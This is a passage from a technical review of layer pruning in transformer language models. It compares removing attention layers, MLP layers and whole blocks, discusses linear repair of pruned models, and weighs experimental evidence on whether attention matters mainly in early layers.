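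Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, found the same conflict between targets in newer models. They compared ShortGPT, an earlier method that ranks whole blocks much as the importance score ranks layers, with a greedy search that removes one block at a time. The search minimised either perplexity on Wikipedia text or errors on MMLU validation questions. They also applied a simple linear repair, described below, to every shortened model in the table.

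| Selection method | Llama-3.1-8B without 8 of 32 blocks: perplexity | MMLU | Qwen3-14B without 10 of 40 blocks: perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 13.7 | 68.4 | 15.0 | 80.8 |
| ShortGPT | 39.4 | 67.1 | 48.2 | 68.4 |
| Search for low perplexity | 22.6 | 27.0 | 21.9 | 24.7 |
| Search on MMLU questions | – | 67.6 | – | 75.1 |

The search for low perplexity produced a model with lower perplexity than ShortGPT's, but its MMLU accuracy was around chance. Su and colleagues explain that MMLU performance depends on middle blocks that have little effect on perplexity, so the search removes them. ShortGPT removed later blocks, which happened to leave those middle blocks in place.

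The scores in the previous results chapter are therefore partly due to a favourable pairing of ranking method and test. He and colleagues ranked layers by a score that tends to pick late layers for removal, then tested the models on multiple-choice questions, some of which depend little on those layers. This pairing isn't always favourable, though. With 8 of its 34 blocks removed, Gemma-3-4B scored 24.1% on MMLU when ShortGPT chose the blocks and 53.0% when they were chosen by a search on MMLU questions, compared with 25% for guessing.

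These comparisons concern whole blocks, but Siddiqui and colleagues removed attention and MLP layers separately, using angle to choose which to remove. Both of their models tolerated losing attention layers better than losing MLP layers, and removing up to a third of Mistral-7B's attention layers did not lower its MMLU accuracy. Loss-based Shapley values worked about as well as the other scores for attention layers, although they had worked badly for blocks. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that these values may be easier to estimate for attention layers than for MLP layers. Another possible explanation is that so many attention layers are dispensable on this test that quite different rankings all select enough of them.

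Zhong and colleagues, who searched using perplexity, and Zhang and colleagues, who searched using changes in the output distribution, also began with attention layers or mainly removed them. So the importance score alone doesn't explain why attention layers tend to be chosen for removal. But the exact number of layers that can be removed depends on the model, the score and the test.

### The disputed loss of four MLP layers

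The conflicting results for Mistral-7B without four MLP layers are still unexplained. He et al. report an MMLU accuracy of 61.7%, while *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* cites a result below 30% from Siddiqui et al.

The selection method could explain this. Siddiqui and colleagues plot their MLP results as one curve for each of the five scores, and give no figure for four layers in their text. If the reading comes from a Shapley curve, the two results hardly conflict, since He and colleagues used a different score and would have removed different layers. But *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* doesn't specify which score it means.

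If the reading comes from the curve for the angle score, the conflict is harder to explain, because the two groups then used nearly the same criterion. But they computed it on different sample texts, and a small change in the ranking can matter if it causes one essential layer to be removed. In each of their four main models, Su and colleagues found three to five pairs of neighbouring blocks, usually including the first ones, where removing just that pair more than doubled perplexity. Sok and colleagues always keep the last block, because ShortGPT reported that removing that block's MLP layer can be catastrophic.

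A misread axis is a less likely cause. Some charts show the fraction of layers removed instead of the number, so a reader could be off by a factor of two. But He and colleagues report 53.3% after eight MLP removals, far above 30%.

The cause is unresolved, but comparing the two lists of removed layers would probably settle it. Until then, the figure of "below 30% after four" is a poor basis for claims about how much a model needs its MLP layers. The results for attention agree much better. According to the same reading, Mistral-7B stays above 60% on MMLU without 12 attention layers, and He and colleagues found that its average score fell by only 3.0 points with that many removed.

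### Comparing equal numbers of parameters

In Llama-2-13B, removing eight MLP layers cuts about twice as many parameters as removing eight attention layers. Each token's vector has 5,120 numbers, and an attention layer has four matrices of 5,120 by 5,120, or about 105 million parameters. An MLP layer in the Llama and Mistral models has three matrices instead of the two in the basic design. In Llama-2-13B, each of the three is 5,120 by 13,824, which gives 212 million parameters per layer.

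An MLP layer has 4.2 times as many parameters as an attention layer in Mistral-7B, and 4.7 times as many in Llama-2-70B. Both models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, so the key and value matrices are much smaller than the other two attention matrices. Their MLP layers are also wide relative to the token vector.

The next table lists these sizes with He and colleagues' average scores over eight tasks. We calculated the matches ourselves from the models' published dimensions, and the amounts removed are only roughly equal.

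| Model | Layers dropped | Parameters removed (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (intact score 68.2) | 8 attention | 0.84 | 68.1 |
| | 4 MLP | 0.85 | 66.9 |
| | 16 attention | 1.68 | 66.1 |
| | 8 MLP | 1.70 | 61.9 |
| Llama-2-70B (intact score 73.9) | 32 attention | 4.8 | 73.8 |
| | 40 attention | 6.0 | 71.5 |
| | 8 MLP | 5.6 | 72.5 |
| | 48 attention | 7.2 | 66.9 |
| | 16 MLP | 11.3 | 65.9 |
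| Mistral-7B (intact score 70.3) | 12 attention | 0.50 | 67.3 |
| | 4 MLP | 0.70 | 66.9 |

In Llama-2-13B, removing attention layers still works better, by 1.2 points at the smaller cut and 4.2 at the larger. Zhong and colleagues compared cuts at equal percentages of parameters and also found that removing attention layers worked better in the two smaller Llama-2 models, until about 17% of the parameters were gone.

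The advantage disappears in Llama-2-70B. Dropping 8 MLP layers removes more parameters than dropping 32 attention layers but fewer than dropping 40, and the resulting score also falls between the scores for those two cuts. For larger cuts, dropping MLP layers is the better choice. Dropping 16 of them removes over 50% more parameters than dropping 48 attention layers, yet the scores differ by only one point. Removing that many parameters from attention alone would require dropping about 75 of the model's 80 attention layers.

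For Mistral-7B, no attention drop and MLP drop remove closely matched numbers of parameters. Dropping 4 MLP layers removed 40% more parameters than dropping 12 attention layers and left almost the same score. The comparison at 8 layers of each type is even less balanced, because 8 MLP layers hold slightly more parameters than all 32 attention layers together.

Counting parameters makes sense when the goal is to fit a model into less memory. When the goal is speed, removing attention layers is again the better choice, because He and colleagues gained far more speed from each attention layer they removed than from each MLP layer. What roles the layers play is a separate question. If a model performs normally on a set of tasks without half of its attention layers, it can do those tasks without moving information between tokens at those depths, however few parameters the layers have. The greater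 damage from removing an MLP layer, though, may be partly due to its larger size rather than a special role in computation. Size can't explain why the effect of removing an attention layer depends on its depth, because all the attention layers within each of these models are the same size.

Sok and colleagues compared removing attention layers alone with removing whole blocks from Gemma-3-4B, cutting 12.5% of the parameters affected by pruning each time. In both cases, they ranked candidates by how strongly the layer's heads attended to the first token, a measure related to attention sinks. To reach 12.5%, they had to remove 23 of the 34 attention layers but only 4 whole blocks.

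| Gemma-3-4B | Perplexity | Average accuracy over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10.2 | 64.8% |
| Without 4 whole blocks | 20.0 | 58.9% |
| Without 23 attention layers | 2.5 million | 33.1% |

A perplexity of 2.5 million is worse than guessing evenly among the roughly 262,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. This is a clear warning against taking a fixed budget from attention alone. It is little evidence about removing only a few attention layers, because 23 of 34 is far beyond the point at which other small models break down. Removing that many meant including layers ranked among the least suitable for removal. Sok and colleagues also didn't report a cut of MLP layers alone, which at this budget would have meant removing about five.

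Another reason they give for removing whole blocks is that, deep in the model, deleting both layers of a block disturbs the residual stream only slightly more than deleting one. He and colleagues' benchmark scores for Llama-2-70B don't fit this well, since dropping 8 whole blocks lowered the scores far more than the combined losses from dropping 8 attention layers and 8 MLP layers separately. A small change to the stream can still change the model's prediction a lot.

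### Thinning every layer instead of dropping some

The comparison can even reverse when researchers remove part of every layer. *Probe Pruning* (Le, Diao and colleagues, 2025) removed 40% of the heads in each attention layer, 40% of the hidden units in each MLP layer, or both. It used three scores to choose which parts to remove and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The perplexity ranges below cover all three scores.

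| Model | Attention thinned | MLP thinned | Both thinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (intact perplexity 6.0) | 15.4–21.1 | 10.9–11.0 | 29.7–43.8 |
| OPT-13B (intact perplexity 11.6) | 11.6–13.2 | 25.1–27.5 | 35.5–42.7 |

In Llama-2-7B, thinning the attention layers did more damage than thinning the MLP layers, even though it removed only about half as many parameters. OPT-13B, an older Meta model, showed the opposite pattern and lost almost nothing when its attention layers were thinned. MLP layers are about twice as large as attention layers in both models, so their relative size doesn't explain the difference.

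The Llama-2-7B result seems to conflict with Tyukin and colleagues' finding that the same model's benchmark scores fell only slightly after the last third of its attention layers was removed. The difference in measures may explain this, since perplexity can rise sharply while multiple-choice accuracy holds up. Another possible explanation is that thinning removes heads from early layers as well as late ones, which would do more harm if the model's spare attention capacity lies mostly in certain layers. Because both the measures and the cuts differ, these results can't separate the two explanations.

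The text used to choose which parts to remove also had a large effect. At a 40% cut, FLAP, one method that Le and colleagues tested, gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 18.5 with Wikipedia text and 38.9 with general web text. Part of that gap arose because the Wikipedia text matched the test material.

Le and colleagues then chose which heads and hidden units to skip separately for each batch of 20 texts. With full information about the batch, a 40% cut to both attention and MLP layers gave a perplexity of 13.6, compared with about 30 for the best fixed choice. Obtaining that information takes more computation than it saves, but using a small sample of each batch took about 1.5% of the intact model's computation and gave a perplexity of 16.8. Many of the heads and units that hurt the model when permanently removed must therefore be unnecessary for some inputs and useful for others. A fixed deletion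 tests whether the model can do without a component across all the test inputs together, which is a stricter condition than being unnecessary for most of them.

### Repairing the model after the cut

The simplest repair is to add back the average output of whatever was removed, which turns zero ablation into mean ablation. Siddiqui and colleagues recorded the average update each block made on sample text and added this constant vector in place of any block they removed.

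The constants raised MMLU accuracy by at least 5 percentage points at some depths of pruning, in both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. So part of the measured damage came from the missing constant, not from lost information about the text. However, accuracy still collapsed at the same point, so the later layers evidently needed something from the removed blocks that varied with the input.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried replacing each missing block with a small trained linear map, a matrix built from two thin ones. A map is more flexible than a constant because its output can vary with its input, but the trained maps did no better than the constants on Llama-2-7B and worse on Mistral-7B. Siddiqui and colleagues think the maps fitted the sample text too closely. They report these repairs for whole blocks, so the results don't show whether adding constants would narrow the gap between attention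 and MLP removal. This would be worth testing, since a model could lose much more from a missing MLP constant than from a missing attention constant.

A larger linear map can recover more. Su and colleagues studied ReplaceMe, a method that needs no further training. Suppose it removes blocks 20 to 25. Let y be the stream in block 19 just before the MLP layer adds its output m. Without repair, block 26 receives y + m. ReplaceMe instead supplies y + mT, where T is a matrix fitted by least squares to bring the result as close as possible to block 25's output in the original model. Multiplying T into the last matrix of block 19's MLP layer avoids adding parameters.

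Su and colleagues computed the true best choices of blocks to remove to learn how good the usual selection methods are. They grouped neighbouring blocks into pairs and tested removing every possible set of up to six pairs from Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and up to four pairs from Qwen3-14B. Including a finer test on the smallest model, they scored about 53,000 sets of removed blocks, each with and without repair.

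Without repair, removing two nearby pairs did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This extra damage shrank as the pairs got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about ten blocks, so the best choice spread the removals out. When four or more pairs were removed, the best unbroken run of blocks gave a perplexity between 18% and 588% above the optimum. Methods that measured each pair once and removed the least harmful ones tended to pick neighbours, and at four pairs their perplexity was 33% above the optimum in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B. A greedy search did better, finding the exact optimum in 13 of 20 cases.

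Su and colleagues tested whether the extra damage arose because losing the average updates pushed the residual stream outside its normal range. The damage remained when they restored those averages, so they attribute it to lost computation. They found some evidence that neighbouring blocks do similar work, and so could replace one another, but only in two of the four models.

Attention layers may differ from whole blocks in this respect. Zhang and colleagues' search, which used no repair, removed every attention layer from block 18 to block 28 of Llama-3-8B. Su and colleagues' results suggest that such an unbroken run would be a poor choice when removing whole blocks. Perhaps the extra damage from removing neighbours comes mainly from losing the MLP layers, or from losing both kinds of layer at once. This is only a conjecture, because the two studies used different models and measures, and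 Su and colleagues didn't remove the two kinds of layer separately.

With the linear repair, the best choice changed to one unbroken run, or one run plus a shorter one, because a single matrix could make up for the joint effect of neighbouring blocks. The results for Llama-3.1-8B without 12 of its 32 blocks show how much the order of decisions matters:

| Blocks chosen by | Repaired? | Perplexity |
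|---|---|---|
| (Intact model) | – | 13.7 |
| Exact optimum without repair | No | 84.2 |
| Exact optimum without repair | Yes | 44.1 |
| ReplaceMe's angle score | Yes | 94.0 |
| Exact optimum with repair | Yes | 35.1 |

At the largest cuts tested on the four models, choosing layers by angle score gave results 11% to 189% worse than the best repaired choice. A search that applied the repair before evaluating each candidate usually found the best choice or came close.

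Su and colleagues also derived a score that corrects the main weakness of the angle. It is based on the KL divergence between the intact and repaired models' predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let δ be the error that remains in the stream after a repair. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so its slope there is also zero. For small errors, the divergence therefore depends on the square of δ, with each direction weighted by how strongly the predictions respond to it. Su and colleagues approximate this by adding up (g · δ)² over all tokens, where g is the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the stream at each token.

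If g has length 3, an error of length 2 along g adds 36 to the gradient-based score, while an error of the same length at right angles to g adds nothing. An angle score can't distinguish the two. For 19 of 22 run lengths, the run with the lowest gradient-based score was within 5% of the best run, compared with 2 of 22 for the angle score. This test covered repaired runs of whole blocks, so the gradient-based score might rank single attention layers less accurately.

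The repair matrix acts on each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, it nearly halved perplexity compared with the best unrepaired cut, so a fixed linear transformation at each position could replace part of what the missing blocks contributed. The best repaired model still had more than twice the intact model's perplexity. The remaining loss could come from attention, from the nonlinear part of the MLP layers, or from both, and removing whole blocks can't show which.

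## Does attention matter mainly in the early layers?

According to the two-phase account, early layers gather information from earlier tokens and later layers process it within each position. If so, a model should depend much more on its early attention layers than on its late ones. Experiments partly support this prediction. The first attention layer matters far more than any other. On short factual questions, models with 6 or 7 billion parameters no longer depend on earlier tokens after about two thirds of their layers. But on other tasks, some of the same models depend on those tokens almost to the last block.

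### Removing one attention layer at a time

A simple way to see where attention matters is to remove each attention layer on its own and measure the damage. Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Attentions Last* while looking for a transformer design that trains faster on several processors. The table gives perplexities for the three largest models they tested.

| Model and test material | Intact | Without the first attention layer | Without one later attention layer (average) |
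|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Wikipedia text | 7.39 | 34.37 | 4.37 |
| CodeLlama-34B, program code | 1.80 | 4.56 | 1.81 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, image captions | 25.12 | 40.94 | 24.75 |

Kim and colleagues divide the perplexity after removing the first attention layer by the average perplexity after removing a later one. The result is 7.9 for Llama-2-7B, 2.5 for CodeLlama-34B and 1.7 for the vision model. These ratios understate the difference in damage because both perplexities include the intact model's perplexity. In CodeLlama-34B, removing the first attention layer adds 2.76 to the perplexity, while removing a later one adds 0.01 on average.

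The figure of 7.9 is doubtful for another reason. Llama-2-7B's perplexity averages 4.37 when one later attention layer is removed, well below the intact model's 7.39. Taken literally, this means deleting almost any attention layer makes the model much better at predicting text, which doesn't fit the other results for this model. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which could come from different test settings for different rows. Removing the first layer still has a large effect, raising perplexity to 4.7 times the intact model's.

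The first layer also stood out in three sizes of GPT-2. In the image classifier ViT-B, removing the first attention layer did far more damage than removing most of the others, but removing the last one was also harmful. Kim and colleagues think the last layer matters because the classifier takes its answer from the last block's output.

These results single out the first layer, which is too narrow a finding to support the two-phase account. Removing any one of the other 47 attention layers in CodeLlama-34B gives perplexities with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so removing the fifth layer can hardly have raised perplexity much more than removing the fortieth. An early gathering phase could still exist if several early layers do overlapping work, so testing the account requires disabling many layers at once.

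The first layer's importance may also have little to do with gathering context. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first block acts as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. Later layers learned to process vectors that the first block had already changed. Without its output, they receive unfamiliar inputs, and part of the damage may come from how they respond to those inputs, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

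Kim and colleagues also measured the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction loss responds to a small change in a layer's output. In Llama-2-7B, the gradient for the first attention layer was 5.9 times the average for the later ones, and in CodeLlama-34B it was 7.0 times. But the residual stream has a small norm in the early layers, so a change of a given size alters its direction more there than in later layers. A large gradient may therefore reflect the first layer's position as well as its contribution. The average also hides wide variation among the later layers of Llama-2-7B, whose gradients have a mean of 86 and a standard deviation of 102.

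### Dropping and swapping whole blocks

Dropping whole blocks produces a different pattern across depth. Lad and colleagues dropped each block in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In a second experiment, they swapped neighbouring blocks, so that block 13, for instance, ran before block 12. They compared the changed models' predictions with the originals' on a million tokens of varied text. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last blocks did the most damage, while deleting or swapping middle blocks did comparatively little.

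Changing the first block ruined the predictions of every model, spreading them over many tokens rather than concentrating them on one wrong token. Swapping the last two blocks had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

So whole blocks matter most at both ends of the model, whereas the two-phase account predicts that attention is needed less with depth. Both can be true if the damage from removing the final blocks comes from losing their MLP layers. Lad and colleagues removed attention and MLP layers separately from GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, and found that removing an MLP layer changed the predictions more in the final layers. Both models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the large models that can lose half of their attention layers.

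Swapping two neighbouring blocks did less harm than dropping one. A swap keeps both blocks but changes the input to each, so having both blocks mattered more than having them in a particular order. Kim and colleagues found that delaying attention's output also did less harm than removing it, though the harm was still large. They kept every attention layer but withheld its output from the MLP layer in the same block, so that the output first reached an MLP layer one block later. CodeLlama-34B's perplexity rose from 1.8 to 37, compared with 1,485 when they removed all attention. Llama-2-7B's rose from 7.4 to 892, compared with 5,340 without any attention. MLP layers evidently use the information that attention has just gathered, but the experiment delayed it in every block at once, so it doesn't show whether late MLP layers rely on it as much as early ones do.

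The swaps also suggest that late attention differs between model families. Lad and colleagues compared what each attention layer added to the residual stream before and after a swap. In the second half of GPT-2 XL, a moved layer's output was similar to its output in its original position and to that of the layer it replaced. In the second half of Pythia 1.4B, the outputs had little in common. They think GPT-2 XL refines its predictions more gradually and has more redundancy because it has 48 blocks, compared with Pythia's 24. The models' training also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

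### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine these results with several other measurements into their hypothesis of four stages of inference.

In the first stage, detokenization, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Some attention heads do this, including one in the second layer of Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier pieces of a word such as "refurbishments" to its last piece.

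The second stage, feature engineering, builds up representations of meaning. To detect it, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the residual stream after each block to predict whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early blocks, peaked near the middle and then declined. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream partway through the model, and found that the next token was still very uncertain at the middle.

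The third stage, prediction ensembling, starts around the midpoint and begins to turn these features into predictions. In this stage, a growing number of MLP neurons raise the scores of particular tokens, and their share peaks at about 85% of the model's depth. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens become more common and the predictions narrow. Lad and colleagues tested this by running groups of five late blocks twice, which made the predictions more certain, consistent with the hypothesis.

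The hypothesis is much more about what MLP layers do late in the model than about whether attention stops mattering there. The ratio of attention output to MLP output has a similar weakness, because it can fall just because the MLP output grows. Suppose an attention layer's output has length 4 at every depth, while the MLP layer's output grows from 4 near the bottom to 16 near the top. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.25, although attention contributes as much as before. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs grow towards the final layers in all 16 models they measured, so at least part of the fall probably comes from the MLP layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also describes the decline in attention's share as gradual and "not dramatic".

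The same paper questions the other main piece of evidence, that early heads attend more to the few tokens just before the current one. If late heads attend less to nearby tokens, they may still be gathering information by attending to more distant tokens or a wider range of them.

### Changing what the late layers can read

A more direct test is to alter the hidden states of earlier tokens partway up the model. This should do little damage if the current token, from which the model predicts the next one, has already collected everything it needs. Amit Ben-Artzy and Roy Schwartz ran such tests in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*. They left the current token untouched and did not retrain any model.

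Their mildest manipulation is freezing. They let all tokens pass through the first k blocks as usual, then stop updating the earlier ones:

state of token i after block ℓ = state of token i after block k, for every ℓ > k and every earlier token i

The current token continues through the remaining blocks, but attention in each of them uses the same frozen states for the earlier tokens. If freezing doesn't hurt performance, the model didn't need to process the earlier tokens any further.

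A harsher manipulation replaces the earlier tokens' states after block k with noise, which then passes through the remaining blocks as usual. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz made the noise either by shuffling the numbers within each vector or by drawing random ones, keeping each vector's original length in both cases. If the model still answers correctly, the current token's state must already contain most of the information the model needs.

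They used four tasks. The first asks for the capitals of 194 countries, and the second consists of sums and differences of two or three single-digit numbers. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, and in the CNN/Daily Mail task it summarises news articles. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, each with 32 blocks, on every task except arithmetic, at which these models were very weak. For that they used Llemma-7B, a model with extra mathematical training.

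The table shows roughly how many blocks must run normally before each manipulation stops lowering the score. The last column gives this number for skipping every attention layer above that point.

| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | All three | 15 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| SQuAD | Llama-2-7B | 18–20 | 25–27 | 27 |
| SQuAD | Yi-6B | 25 | Always lower | Always lower |
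| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | 30 | Always lower | Always lower |
| News summaries | Llama-2-7B | 20 | Always lower | Always lower |
| News summaries | Mistral-7B | Slightly lower | Always lower | Always lower |
| Arithmetic | Llemma-7B | 16 | Last tenth of the model | Chance level |

The table leaves out Yi-6B's summaries because the paper's accounts of them conflict. According to the text, Yi matches its normal score under every manipulation of the top layers, but according to a caption, no model withstands any manipulation except freezing.

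On the capitals task, the manipulated model usually scored near chance below some critical block, and its score rose sharply above that block. The critical block ranged from 8, for freezing in Llama-2-7B, to 25, for shuffled noise in Yi-6B. Arithmetic accuracy instead rose steadily with depth. The trend was similar for problems with two and three numbers, although Llemma solved about 80% of the two-number problems and only about 50% of the three-number problems.

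Mistral-7B on SQuAD is the clearest exception. Even freezing lowered its score unless at least 30 of the 32 blocks had run normally. With noise, neither Mistral nor Yi ever fully recovered on this task. Both models' scores rose sharply from chance level somewhere between blocks 15 and 23, which Ben-Artzy and Schwartz count as support for two phases. The sharp rise suggests that much of the necessary information, though not necessarily all of it, has moved by then. The remaining loss could come from information not yet fetched or from the disturbance that noise itself causes.

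In another experiment, the researchers took the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the state of "Italy" after a given block with the state of "France" at the same depth from a different prompt. They paired only countries whose names had the same number of tokens. The model answered "Paris" when they made the replacement early, but still answered "Rome" when they made it in the top third. All three models had a clear transition point between the two answers.

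This is stronger evidence than the noise test in one respect, because the replacement is the kind of state that the later layers normally receive. If attention in the top third were still retrieving the country, it would have retrieved a usable "France". The late layers must have been relying on information that had already reached the last token. However, the test covers a question that depends on a single word, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of answers that must combine several parts of a long text.

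### Why freezing does less than it seems to

Later attention layers can still read earlier tokens after their states are frozen. Suppose the state of "Italy" already contains "Rome" after block 16, and attention moves it to the last token in block 22. Freezing the earlier tokens after block 16 doesn't change the answer, because attention in block 22 can still copy "Rome" from the frozen state. Removing attention from block 17 upwards would prevent "Rome" from reaching the last token. A model can therefore be robust to freezing in its whole upper half while still depending on attention there.

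The gap between the freezing and noise thresholds roughly indicates how long attention keeps using the earlier tokens after they are ready. On capitals, the gap runs from about block 15 to somewhere between blocks 20 and 25. On arithmetic, it runs from block 16 to the last tenth of the model, so Llemma may use the numbers through most of its upper half. These estimates are upper limits because noise also adds meaningless content to the current token's stream, so it may do damage even in layers where the model no longer needs the earlier tokens.

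*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* supports the same limited conclusion by other means. Its interventions show that later layers have minimal effect on predictions at later positions in the text, so late computation at a token seems to serve mainly the prediction made at that token. This agrees with the freezing results and is good evidence that the late states of earlier tokens are of little use to later ones. It leaves open whether attention in the late layers still brings the current token any information from earlier tokens.

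When freezing does no harm, a model can do without both the attention and the MLP layers above block k at every earlier position, but it still has to process the current token in those layers. So the second phase, in which the model processes the information it has gathered, may matter mainly at the position where it is about to predict the next token.

### Skipping all late attention

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested whether the upper layers still need information from earlier tokens by removing every attention layer above a given block and keeping the MLP layers. The effect on the capitals, SQuAD and summary tasks was similar to that of shuffled noise. In Llama-2-7B, the last 5 of 32 attention layers were therefore unnecessary on SQuAD, and perhaps the last 7 to 12 on capitals.

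These numbers are lower than the benchmark results in earlier chapters might suggest. When Tyukin and colleagues removed the last third of the attention layers from Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, both models' average scores on multiple-choice tests fell by less than two points. In Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's tests, the model has to produce the exact answer, which may reveal damage that is hidden when it only has to choose between four options. The researchers also require a return to the full original score, which is stricter than allowing a loss of a point or two.

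Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report a different result for arithmetic, where skipping attention reduced Llemma to chance level in all cases. They suggest that the model has to use attention all the way to the top layers because every token in a sum is essential.

The noise results make this explanation incomplete. Adding noise to the earlier tokens in the top tenth of the model left arithmetic accuracy close to normal, so by then the model no longer needed their contents. If skipping attention there also gave chance-level results, as the paper's wording implies, the model must have lost something other than new information from those tokens. A head can also attend to the current token, which the noise test leaves intact, and attention layers may add a fairly constant vector that later layers depend on. Skipping attention removes both contributions. Replacing each late attention layer's output with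 its average (mean ablation) would show how much of the damage comes from losing that vector.

### Attention in factual recall

Studies of how models recall facts find that attention has a role well above the first layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces what happens when a model completes a statement about a person, place or thing. In the lower part of the model, MLP layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's tokens. In later layers, attention extracts the fact needed to complete the statement and carries it to the last token.

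At the subject's position, much of the processing comes before the important attention step, which is nearly the reverse of attending first and processing later. For the question about Italy, the lower MLP layers would add several facts to the state of "Italy", including its capital, and attention would later pick out "Rome". The capitals results fit this sequence well. Freezing was harmless after about 15 blocks, when the country's state would already contain the fact, but noise still did harm for another 5 to 10 blocks, until the last token had received the fact. This is a plausible way to combine the two studies, but they used different models and it hasn't been tested directly.

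Geva and colleagues located these steps partly by attention knockout, which prevents one position from attending to another in chosen layers. This is more selective than dropping an attention layer, because the remaining connections keep working. As with layer dropping, though, information may already have passed between the two positions in earlier layers, possibly through other tokens, so a connection may matter even if blocking it does no harm. If blocking it does cause harm, the model needed the connection at that depth, despite any information passed earlier. Their evidence that attention is needed for extraction is therefore stronger than any knockout evidence that it is unnecessary elsewhere.

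They also found that attention layers often contain the mapping from subject to fact in their weights. So, at least in factual recall, moving information and transforming it are partly the same step. For example, the layer that carries "Rome" to the last token may also help produce "Rome" from the information at "Italy".

### How far up does "early" reach?

"Early" could mean the first layer, the first half of the model, or everything below the last third. The first layer alone can't be enough, because a model that can spare other layers one at a time still needs them as a group. When He and colleagues removed 16 of Llama-3-8B's 32 attention layers, its accuracy collapsed on some tasks, even though their importance score doesn't select the first layer for removal. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also reduced models to chance accuracy by applying noise well above the first block.

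Earlier tokens no longer need processing after about the first half of the layers, at least in tasks involving capitals and arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues were also able to remove a long run of attention layers from the upper half of Llama-3-70B, which suggests that some large models need attention almost only in the first half. However, their search left most of the lower half untested.

For short factual questions, the last token needs to read the other tokens through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, not just the early ones. On SQuAD, it needed to do so up to block 27 in Llama-2-7B, and in Yi and Mistral there was no point after which it could stop. Models trained from scratch with most of their attention in the early layers tend to do well, as a later chapter discusses, but that concerns what training can achieve rather than what existing models use.

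The need for attention may not fall steadily towards the final layers. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the unbroken runs of removed attention layers ended at block 70 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and block 28 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, so the search kept at least some attention above those blocks. A model might gather most of its context early, process it over many blocks, and use attention again just before it predicts.

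Model size could also move the boundary. None of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's models has more than 7 billion parameters, and larger models can do without a greater share of their attention layers. A 70-billion-parameter model may finish gathering information from earlier tokens at a smaller fraction of its depth, but there seems to be no noise or replacement test at that size. The boundary may also differ between tokens, since Lad and colleagues warn that their stages describe averages and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

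### Where late attention looks

Recent studies of models that process images or long chains of reasoning complicate the idea that attention finishes gathering information in the early layers. These studies record where attention goes at each layer, without removing any of it.

*Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) examined questions about one object in a picture that also contained a distracting one, and marked the 128 pieces of the image that received the most attention from the text. In early layers, these pieces covered both objects about equally. Towards the middle, they covered more of the relevant object and less of the distractor, and in later layers they covered less of both. The layer with the sharpest focus varied substantially between questions, so a single boundary for the whole model would be misleading even on one kind of task.

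*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) locates the useful attention in later layers. In its examples, the first layer spread attention almost evenly over the image, layers 6 to 11 paid the image little attention, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on the regions that contained the evidence for the answer. The two findings may conflict less than the words "middle" and "deep" suggest, since in a model with 32 blocks, layers 16 to 26 would run from the midpoint to about four fifths of the way up. In both studies, the early layers attend to the image without focusing on the parts relevant to the question.

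Later layers also attend further back in chains of reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) reports that, in small models, the layers up to layer 13 alternated between attending to nearby reasoning steps and to the whole chain, while layers 14 to 27 attended mainly to the whole chain. This fits the objection that layers with less local attention may be attending to more distant text.

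High attention weights don't show that the model uses what it attends to. A head may focus on the right part of an image but add almost nothing useful to the residual stream, or add something that another head has already supplied. So these studies can't show that removing late attention would do harm, but they do show that it isn't just directed at uninformative tokens. They also identify the tasks on which removal experiments would be the hardest test of the two-phase account.

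Distant information could also reach the last token without late layers attending far back. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that tokens pass information along in steps. Each token absorbs the meaning of relevant earlier tokens, so by the higher layers a token in the middle of a text also contains a compressed summary of what came before it. Later layers then "need not re-scan the full prefix". They might still need some attention to read the nearby tokens that hold these summaries, which they could do if their attention were limited to a shorter range but not if it were skipped entirely.

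### Models that fit less well

Alibaba's Qwen models depart from the Llama pattern in several tests. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* compares the importance scores of attention layers in five models. In Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, early attention layers generally score higher than late ones. In the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen-3, only the first layer scores notably higher, and the trend over the rest is less consistent. Later layers are still more likely candidates for removal.

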